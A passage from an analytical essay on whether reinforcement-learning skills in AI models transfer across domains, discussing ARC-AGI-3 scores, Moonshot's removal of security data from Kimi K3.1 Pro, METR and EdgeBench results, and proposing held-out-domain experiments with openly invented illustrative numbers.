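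Astra had to work out the rules for itself even in the adapted harness, though The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap between Astra's two scores as a reason for scepticism. The gap suggests that Astra can learn a game but often loses track of what it has learned when it has to rely on its own notes. In the adapted harness it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best standard score.

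Familiarity could explain part of the gap, since OpenAI presumably trained Astra with its own memory system. Bai and colleagues' model lost almost 12 points when its harness changed. However, the team behind Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its own harness, compared with an existing score of 30.16%. Anthropic didn't build that harness, so better memory and tools probably matter more than familiarity.

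### Whether the models had practised similar games

ARC Prize takes its official scores from games it keeps hidden. The organisation's report on its previous competition, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), explains that this reduces the risk of overfitting and contamination. A developer can't easily train on the hidden games, but could still write thousands of games like the 25 public ones and train on those. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra doesn't discuss whether OpenAI did this.

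Scores on the public games are much less informative. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, describes an agent using GPT-5.6 that won all 183 levels of these games and wrote manuals for them. A weaker model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, then read the manuals and scored 96.42, slightly above the human baseline of 95.4. A model can therefore play a game well after another model has worked it out. An entrant in ARC Prize's competition also found that results on the public games poorly predicted results on the official leaderboard.

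In records of individual games, Astra's play looks like transfer from programming. Astra invented a compact notation for each game's state and its own plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for an ordered series of changes to coloured mechanisms. When ARC Prize let it run code, Astra wrote a program to navigate the maze, added rules for combat, then modelled the patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. People in the human tests had no such tools, so this part of the analysis isn't a fair comparison with them.

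A model that had practised thousands of puzzle games might develop the same habits, so the records show how Astra learns a game but not where it got that ability.

Astra also learned the games efficiently. With the adapted harness and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected that even models able to solve the games would need far more exploration than people. Astra's results are strong evidence that current models can learn unfamiliar rules during a session. They don't show that models learn efficiently in training, because the action count leaves out everything Astra practised beforehand.

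Someone who favours the coverage explanation would reply that the games are easy to cover in training. ARC Prize acknowledges that their format is narrow, with deterministic rules and fixed goals. Patel could add that learning a game in one sitting is very different from learning a job over months. If OpenAI didn't train on similar games, the result would be one of the best examples of transfer so far. If it did, the result would resemble Procgen, where agents handled new levels after practising on thousands of others.

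### Pokémon and the size of the spillover

Successive versions of Anthropic's Claude have become better at Pokémon, and Strands Agents reports that Claude Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed* using a harness that took screenshots. According to a notice on the public stream "Claude Plays Pokémon", Claude has never trained on any Pokémon game. If so, its progress must have come from other training.

Sceptics suspect that developers optimize for any test that attracts attention, and the software for running Pokémon already exists. The notice directly addresses that suspicion, but it doesn't rule out practice on other video games. Claude could also have read some of the web's many Pokémon guides in pretraining. ARC-AGI-3's hidden games have no published guides, so practice on similar games is a more likely explanation for performance on them than prior knowledge.

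People who agree that RL transfers can still disagree about how much. One sceptic in an online debate guessed that a model improves less than 10% as much on tasks without a verifier as on the tasks it practises, close to the 8% that Xi and colleagues measured between environments in a small model. An opponent guessed that a model needs three to ten times as much practice to get the same improvement on a nearby task without a verifier. His example was training on Olympiad problems to get better at judging which of two proofs is clearer.

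These guesses sound similar, but they can imply very different amounts of transfer. Suppose a model is equally good at two tasks, and each tenfold increase in practice on the first adds 10 points to its score. A thousandfold increase then adds 30 points. If the second task needs ten times as much of this practice for the same improvement, it gains as much as the first would from a hundredfold increase:

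$$10 \times \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{1000}{10}\right) = 20\ \text{points}$$

That is two thirds of the direct gain, whereas the sceptic would expect less than 3 points.

Another participant suggested that RL mainly teaches useful working habits, such as writing notes that don't confuse the model later, reading documentation before coding, and running tests afterwards. Backtracking after a mistake is another plausible example. Such habits could help with many more jobs than knowing where to put a function in a particular kind of program. The sceptic accepted gains of this kind but said people had expected much more.

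### A model trained without hacking material

The Chinese developer Moonshot gave an unusual estimate of transfer in October 2026. According to the Kimi launch announcement, its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including RL across hundreds of domains. As Moonshot scaled up post-training, the model became steadily better at exploiting flaws in software. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this improvement to security-related material in the midtraining data and security tasks in the RL mix.

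Moonshot intended to publish the model's weights, so it removed security-related data from both stages but kept general coding tasks. It then used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel to test the released model and a version trained with the security data included. A model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

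The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model 81%, as Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports. Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%. The released model therefore kept most of the improvement:

$$\frac{81.0-33.3}{90.5-33.3} = \frac{47.7}{57.2} \approx 0.83$$

Allowing three attempts makes the difference between high scores look smaller. If all tasks were equally hard, attempts were independent and K3 also had three attempts, the success rates per attempt would be about 13% for K3, 43% for the released model and 54% for the version without the cuts. By that measure, the released model kept a little over 70% of the uncut version's improvement over K3.

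This suggests substantial transfer, because the model became much better at hacking even though Moonshot tried to keep hacking out of its additional training. That is hard to reconcile with Sutton's remark that there is no transfer anywhere. But the result is better evidence of transfer from coding to a neighbouring skill than of transfer to a new kind of work.

Ordinary debugging is close to exploit development, since a programmer who traces a crash to a memory error has already done much of the work of finding an exploitable flaw. Ordinary codebases also contain fixes for security problems, and Moonshot's filter may have missed some of them. The whole result is therefore consistent with the coverage view, because coding practice would have covered most of what the test required.

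K3 already had considerable hacking knowledge before the extra training, since it solved a third of the tasks. RL on code may have made the use of that knowledge more reliable without teaching new techniques, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The comparison with K3 also can't separate the effect of variety from that of more training, because K3.1 Pro had much more coding practice and RL.

Even if most of the skill transferred, direct practice on the security data still halved the failure rate, from 19% to 9.5%. A lab that wanted the best security model would buy security environments, as Patel's argument about office skills assumes.

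The figures come from one internal test by a company that wants to appear both capable and careful. An outside evaluation supports the claim that the older model, K3, was well behind the frontier. In tests that the US standards agency NIST published with the UK's AI Security Institute, K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best US models completed 28.5. Those tests don't show how removing the data affected K3.1 Pro.

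### Uneven results on research and office work

If training produced a fully general skill, one might expect a model that excels at difficult code to be at least competent at related work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from August to mid-October, the company's coding agents completed 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs without human help, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs and serves models.

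Critics could take this as a sign that skills don't carry over reliably even within one company, but it may also be that watching a training run for problems is easier than writing fast, correct code for thousands of processors. The 25% is also surprising if the coverage view is right, because a program can measure whether serving code works and how fast it runs. A defender of that view could answer that each attempt takes a lot of resources to test, or that OpenAI's unpublished systems differ from the code the agents were trained on. OpenAI's estimates don't show which of these explanations is correct.

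The rates are rising for longer tasks as well as shorter ones. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rise in success rates could reflect broad improvement, but OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. If researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents fail, the rates would rise even if the model had not improved. The table could also understate the real improvement, because researchers may have started assigning more ambitious tasks.

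METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

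METR also tested work that depends more on judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the inclusion of more creative tasks and said the weak results on open-ended work didn't surprise him.

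We would expect this pattern if RL mainly improves performance on tasks that a program can grade. But Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, which Amodei would expect if skill transfers from verifiable tasks. Developers also train on human ratings, so we can't tell from either the improvement or the remaining weakness how much skill transfers from RL with verifiers. Supporters of covering more tasks with environments can add that probably few developers have built environments for designing evaluations, and that METR's experts have now shown one way to score that work.

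Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The results suggest that models can do well on benchmarks and still be far from producing finished work. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against detailed criteria. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

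An optimist would emphasize the 65%, which is a high score for varied work that requires gathering context and using several tools. Patel would probably emphasize the remaining third, because an employer still needs a person to find and fix those faults. A supporter of coverage would ask whether the same faults recur, since developers could build training tasks for them. Epoch is a small research organisation, so its tasks don't represent office work in general.

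Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch's index by subject. Astra scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. These differences may reflect what each company chose to train on, in which case practice in one subject didn't fully make up for less practice in another. But scores on many kinds of benchmark have risen together, which allows Epoch to combine them in one index. Optimists can attribute this to a shared general skill, and supporters of coverage to developers training on all these subjects at once.

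Uneven performance limits what models can do in practice. In the discussion that Patel hosted in September 2026, Schulman said that work gets held up where a model has worse judgement or can't check itself well enough. A model that writes far more code than a person therefore doesn't make a researcher a hundred times more productive. Uneven performance doesn't prove that transfer is weak, though, because tasks differ in difficulty and people are uneven too.

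### Improvement over a long task

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance Seed, the AI research division of TikTok's parent company, tracks whether models learn as they work on a task, which a single score after a fixed amount of work can't show. It contains 134 tasks on which an agent can work for at least 12 hours: 39 in science or machine learning, 36 in software, 19 in optimization, 19 in professional work such as finance and law, 13 in formal mathematics and eight in games. Experts needed an average of 57.2 hours per task, and up to 320.

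The agent can test its work any number of times and can also submit it to a judge. The judge runs hidden tests or applies private criteria, then returns a score or comments. For professional tasks, the comments imitate a client's feedback on successive drafts. The evaluation system also scores the work at regular intervals without showing the agent the results.

The ByteDance team ran five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, three times on each task. Individual runs were irregular, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs. Averaged over all 134 tasks, the best score so far followed a smooth curve:

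$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^\beta}$$

Here *t* is the time spent on the task, *S*ₘₐₓ is the score the curve approaches, and *t*ₘᵢd is the time at which it reaches half of that score. A larger β makes the rise steeper. With invented values of *S*ₘₐₓ = 60 points, *t*ₘᵢd = 3 hours and β = 1, the average score would be 30 points after three hours, 40 after six and 48 after twelve, so the last six hours would add less than the three before them.

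The team explains the shape by treating a task as a network of parts, in which finishing one part makes related parts easier. In the simplest case, each finished part helps every unfinished part equally. If *x* is the finished share and *u* is the logarithm of time, then

$$\frac{dx}{du} = \beta x(1-x)$$

Progress is slow at first because little is finished, and slow at the end because little remains. Solving this equation gives the curve above. The data support an S-shaped curve more strongly than they support this explanation, because three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. Their typical errors were between 0.398 and 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for this curve and 0.717 for a straight line in the logarithm of time.

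When the team fitted the curve to just the first 6.5 hours, its forecasts for the rest of the 12 hours also had a typical error below one point for every model.

Agents did better when they built on continuous experience than when they restarted from scratch, and a longer working memory also helped. These results indicate that the agents used what they had found out earlier in the task. A rising curve of the best score so far isn't enough to show learning, because that score can't fall and independent guesses would sometimes raise it.

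Among models released since September 2025, learning speed doubled about every three months. This fits the optimists' prediction that training on more kinds of task will produce better in-context learners. But these models also differ in size, pretraining and memory, and a model that already knows more about a subject can improve faster without being a better learner. Many of the tasks also involve software and mathematics, which developers train on heavily, so someone who favors the coverage explanation could attribute much of the improvement to that training.

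Patel and Sutton care more about whether this kind of learning can continue for months. The ByteDance team extended some runs to 72 hours, using 18 tasks and two models, and the curve kept its shape. Patel gives a new employee six months to become useful, which at 40 hours a week is about 1,040 hours, or 14 times as long as those runs. The team also chose tasks that support continued improvement and supplied a judge for each one, while many employees have to learn with much less frequent feedback.

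## Which tests could separate general learning from wide coverage

Almost every result for current models fits more than one of the three views. A better test would measure something about which the views make different predictions:

| Measurement | Variety produces general competence | The generalization gap persists | Wide coverage is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in a held-out domain as other training domains are added | Keeps rising, even if the added domains are unlike it | Barely rises | Rises mainly when an added domain resembles it |
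| Practice needed to master a new environment as earlier ones accumulate | Falls, even for unfamiliar kinds of work | Stays high | Falls only for close variants of practised environments |
| New environments needed per new skill | Falls towards zero | Stays about constant, and jobs keep requiring new skills | Stays about constant, but a finite list of skills covers most paid work |
| Score on an unfamiliar test, on release and months later | Already high on release | Low on release, and higher later only if developers train for it | Low on release, then high once developers add similar environments |

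Critics and supporters of coverage make similar predictions because both can accept that transfer is weak. They disagree about how much of the world's work training can cover, and no training experiment can settle that. An annual survey could help, in which researchers pick 1,000 tasks at random from real workplaces and count how many closely resemble a training environment. If the share rose from 40% to 75% in three years, coverage would be catching up. If it stayed at 40% while developers doubled the number of environments, either jobs would be producing new tasks as fast as developers covered old ones, or the new environments would mostly repeat the old ones.

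A rising score on a well-known test such as ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence, because all three views can explain it. Testers could learn more by writing two tests of different kinds that are about equally hard for people and for current models. They would publish one, chosen at random, and keep the other secret. A year later, they would run old and new models on the secret test on the same day, so that no developer could have seen it beforehand. The difference between the gains on the two tests would estimate the effect of training aimed at the published one. For example, if scores rose by 40 points on the published test and 5 on the secret one, that training would explain about 35 points. Testers would need several such pairs, since any two tests may differ by chance. Even then, a rise on the secret tests could come from broader coverage, so a stronger experiment has to control the training.

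### Removing a whole domain

He et al. provide much of the design for such a test. They varied the number of environments while keeping the amount of practice fixed, but they trained and tested each model within one kind of work. To test far transfer, researchers would hold out an entire domain and vary the number of other domains used in training.

Suppose researchers have 14 domains, including programming, customer service, web search and simulated chemistry, and they hold out simulated biology experiments. They train copies of one model on 1, 4 or 12 of the other domains. Each copy gets 240 environments, split evenly among its domains, so a copy trained on 12 domains gets 20 from each. All copies get the same number of tasks and the same amount of computation. The researchers then repeat the experiment with other domains held out and different random choices of training domains, because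 one lucky pairing of training and held-out domains could otherwise decide the result.

If the total is fixed, each domain gets less practice as domains are added, which could hide a benefit of variety. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, trained agents on up to 200 kinds of image-based environment with a fixed amount of computation, and performance fluctuated or fell as they added more. Interference between environments may be part of the reason. One model trained on a mixture did 10.7% worse than separate models trained on one environment each, but only 1.3% worse when the same environments used text instead of images. The domain experiment should therefore use several budgets. If the curve is flat at a small budget but rises at a large one, that would suggest the flat curve came from too little practice in each domain rather than a lack of transfer.

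The researchers also have to decide beforehand what could transfer, for reasons given in *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks. If practice tasks demonstrate the exact procedure that the test requires, the agent may have improved only by reusing a template. When practice and test have nothing in common, an agent that could learn may still show no improvement. GDPevo spreads simple rules across five practice tasks and recombines them in five test tasks. For the biology domain, the researchers might list skills that other domains also teach, such as keeping records, reading a manual and changing one thing at a time.

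### First attempts and learning speed

Each copy would first attempt the biology tasks without any practice in that domain. It would then practise in the domain until it reached a set success rate, such as 60%, and the researchers would count the attempts it needed. Zhang and colleagues similarly propose judging an agent by its performance after a fixed number of adaptation steps in a new environment.

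Testing an agent on its first attempts at new tasks can favour more varied training than testing it after it has trained on those tasks. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained small agents on ten successive sets of tasks in Banyan, a grid world where an agent combines objects in the right order to make a target object. With 16 map layouts and 16 recipe structures per set, the agent's final success rate rose from 69% on the first set to 94% on the tenth. With 256 of each, the agent had the best first-attempt scores, starting each new set at about the level it had reached on the last, but it finished the tenth at only 81%. Larger networks and several methods designed for continual learning didn't eliminate this shortfall, though language models may behave differently.

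Before seeing any results, researchers should also choose the period over which they will measure learning. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) uses a test task that shares as little as possible with earlier practice. The task has a new prompt format and new answer words, and it requires three answers in a row. The gain is the average performance over the first eight weight updates minus performance before the first update. The researchers chose that window before generating the practice data.

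### Two possible results

Suppose the researchers decide before training that chemistry is the domain closest to biology and that the other 12 are distant. All the numbers below are invented.

| Training | Favours transfer: first attempt | Favours transfer: attempts to reach 60% | Favours coverage: first attempt | Favours coverage: attempts to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 12% | 10,000 | 12% | 10,000 |
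| 1 distant domain | 15% | 8,000 | 14% | 9,000 |
| 4 distant domains | 23% | 4,000 | 15% | 8,800 |
| 12 distant domains | 32% | 2,300 | 15% | 8,700 |
| Chemistry and 3 distant domains | 27% | 3,200 | 29% | 4,500 |

In the result that favours transfer, adding distant domains keeps helping, and 12 of them help more than a smaller set that includes chemistry. Quadrupling the number of distant domains halves the attempts needed. In the result that favours coverage, one distant domain helps slightly, perhaps by teaching the model to use tools and finish its work, but 11 more add almost nothing, whereas swapping one distant domain for chemistry adds 14 points.

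Without the last row, coverage alone could explain a steady rise, because adding domains at random also makes it more likely that one of them closely resembles the test.

A further comparison would be with a copy trained only on biology with the same budget. If it scored 72%, a gain of 60 points over the starting model, then training on the 12 distant domains would produce a third of that gain in the first result (32%) and a twentieth in the second (15%). With 400 test tasks, each score has a standard error of about two points, so the difference between 14% and 15% could easily be chance, but the difference between 15% and 32% is very unlikely to be.

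It is quite possible that chemistry would help a lot and distant domains a little. In that case, it would be useful to test whether the benefit of distant domains was still growing at 12.

### Other explanations

If the starting model's training data is secret, the model might already have been trained on biology tasks, which would ruin the experiment. University researchers can avoid this by using a model whose developers have published all of its training data. The additional experiments by He and colleagues took about 13,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, so a small version is affordable. Only a leading lab could run the experiment on a frontier model, and the lab would have to remove biology from midtraining as well as RL, as Moonshot did with security data for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

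Pretraining is harder to control because nobody can remove every trace of biology from a web-sized corpus. Comparing each copy with the same starting model helps, but RL might still only bring out what the model learned in pretraining. Cheng et al. suspected this in their experiments, where training in other domains also helped more with easy problems than with hard ones. The held-out domains should therefore include one invented after pretraining, such as a laboratory whose organisms follow made-up rules. If training in distant domains helped with real biology but not with the invented domain, the better explanation would be that RL brought out existing knowledge. The training sets should also be equally difficult. He et al. checked this by giving the starting model eight attempts per task. It solved 18.6% to 19.9% of the tasks in each set, although the sets had different numbers of environments.

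Published tests soon become training targets. One remedy is to let every model practise before comparing them. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained each model briefly on one worked example, then on the test questions without their answers, rewarding it for giving its own most common answer. Before this practice, specialized versions of a Qwen mathematics model scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. The practice nearly eliminated that gap, though a version trained on the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage. In the domain experiment, every copy could get the same short practice with the answer format, using material unrelated to biology. Longer practice would hide differences in learning speed, because slower learners would have time to catch up.

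Harness adaptation can also be mistaken for transfer. A copy trained in 12 domains may have seen more kinds of tools and instructions than a copy trained in one, so it may handle the test's software better even if it knows no more about experiments. To prevent this, researchers could train every copy on the same mixture of harnesses, then test them all in two or three harnesses that none had used. If the 12-domain copy lost its advantage in one of these, that advantage would have come from familiarity with the software.

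### Measuring distance and diversity

The experiment needs a way to decide that chemistry is close to biology and customer service is not. Zhang and colleagues define the distance between two environments *E* and *E′* by how differently they respond to an agent:

$$d(E,E') = \sup_{\pi}\, D\big(P(z_{1:H}\mid \pi,E),\ P(z_{1:H}\mid \pi,E')\big)$$

Here *z* is the record of observations, actions and feedback over *H* steps, π is a way of acting, and *D* measures the difference between two probability distributions. The supremum is the largest difference that any way of acting could expose. Researchers can't try every way of acting, so they would use a fixed set of probing agents.

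A large distance between two environments doesn't always mean that skills won't transfer. Renaming every command makes an environment respond very differently to an agent that uses the old names, but a good model would adjust in minutes. Transfer also often depends on direction. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, practice at searching helped with shopping far more than the reverse. A distance measure that is the same in both directions can't predict both results.

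Comparing code has a similar weakness, because two shop environments with different code can still require the same skill. *Agent World Model* (2026) reports that 1,000 synthetic environments had no structurally duplicated functions and shared almost no names, but this doesn't show that they required different skills. Zhu and colleagues instead had a model break recorded attempts into abilities, such as identifying a target's position, and found 72 core abilities in their 200 environments. They also compared the weight changes produced by training on different environments. A set of 30 environments covered all 72 abilities, and training on it could outperform training on all 200. Comparing abilities is more relevant to transfer than comparing code, although the list of abilities depends on the model that labels them.

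In 2021, soon after DeepMind announced its first XLand agents, three researchers proposed looking for scaling laws of generalization in RL. XLand was far from any real job, so forecasters needed to know how much more computation agents would need as problems became more complex. The researchers suggested varying complexity, network size and training in generated worlds, then measuring the computation required to reach a given level of performance on new tasks. They recommended simple two-dimensional worlds for anyone without DeepMind's resources.

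They measured complexity partly by the numbers of possible states, games and actions. An agent that stores one action for every combination of state and game has

$$|A|^{|S|\times|G|}$$

possible policies. With four actions, ten states and five games, that is 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, and a sixth game multiplies it by about a million. The researchers expected this to be a severe overestimate of the real difficulty, because networks can treat similar states and games alike.

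Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued that the field lacked a basic law for how far more examples can make up for less diverse problems. He added that nobody could say in what sense one collection of text was more diverse than another. XLand's adjustable settings didn't provide a measure of diversity, since some matter much more than others. He suggested generating many short random programs, training networks on the output of different numbers of them, and measuring how much extra data made up for having fewer programs. For real data, he suggested checking whether different parts of a network were needed to fit different parts of the data.

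Researchers have since tried some of what Branwen suggested. The regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues used randomly generated tasks in a similar way. A study by He and colleagues compared the effects of adding worlds and adding variants of each world when training language models. Starting from four worlds with 16 variants each, doubling the number of worlds helped about as much as tripling the number of variants. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites a study that scaled training to 400 environments, and concludes that gains from adding environments soon level off if the environments aren't diverse.

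In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind fitted scaling laws in two games and used them to predict agents' performance with up to 100 times more computation. Average reward was a poor basis for prediction, so they rated agents by how often each outscored the others on the same levels. In one game, agents stopped fighting enemies once they had learned to enter a dungeon, and for a while a smaller network did better than a larger one. The team therefore doubts that one law fits every environment. They studied each game separately, so their laws don't account for the diversity of environments. None of these studies withholds a whole domain from training while varying the number of other domains.

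### What laboratories could disclose

A lab could publish counts of its distinct environments, and of how they differ, without publishing the environments themselves. He et al. report, for example, that 2,048 generated mathematics environments contained only 256 distinct ones. Of the 256, 94 differed in their tools, 88 in how they stored data and 74 only in how they responded to actions. Similar counts for a frontier model would show how varied its training environments were.

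Labs could also report how much their training tasks overlap with public tests. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, checking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a check would catch copied problems, but not thousands of new tasks written in a test's style. To address that, a lab would have to state which kinds of task it left out of training and report scores on them before and after RL.

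The most useful figure would be how much practice a model needed on each successive environment of the same kind, which can't be inferred from purchases. A lab could set the practice needed for the first accounting program to 100 and report, say, 30 for the fifth and 8 for the twentieth. Competitors would learn little from these figures about how to build the environments. An outside auditor could check the claims against the full list of environments. To prove that nobody changed the list after a test came out, the lab could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it beforehand. This is a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the list.

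### Setting a human baseline

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which adapts animal-cognition tests for AI, recommends considering a participant's evolutionary history, upbringing, previous training and familiarity with the equipment, as psychologists do when they compare animal species. For the biology domain, researchers could recruit people with no laboratory training, technicians from other sciences, and working biologists. Everyone would get the same instructions, tools and scoring as the model, plus time to get used to the software. The researchers would record first attempts and the hours each person needed to reach 60%. They would also report the hours spent by people who gave up, because leaving them out would make the human baseline look too good.

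Suppose, again with invented numbers, that untrained people need 20 hours of practice and that each of the model's attempts equals half an hour of human work. In the result that favours transfer, the model trained on 12 distant domains needs 2,300 attempts, or 1,150 hours, about 58 times as much practice as a person. The model would have learned a great deal from varied training but would still learn much less efficiently than people do.

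Amodei could object that people bring evolution and decades of experience to those 20 hours. An invented domain would reduce that advantage but couldn't remove it. The change in the ratio as training becomes more varied is therefore more informative. Going from one distant domain to 12 cuts the ratio from 200 to 58 in the result that favours transfer, but only from 225 to 218 in the result that favours coverage.
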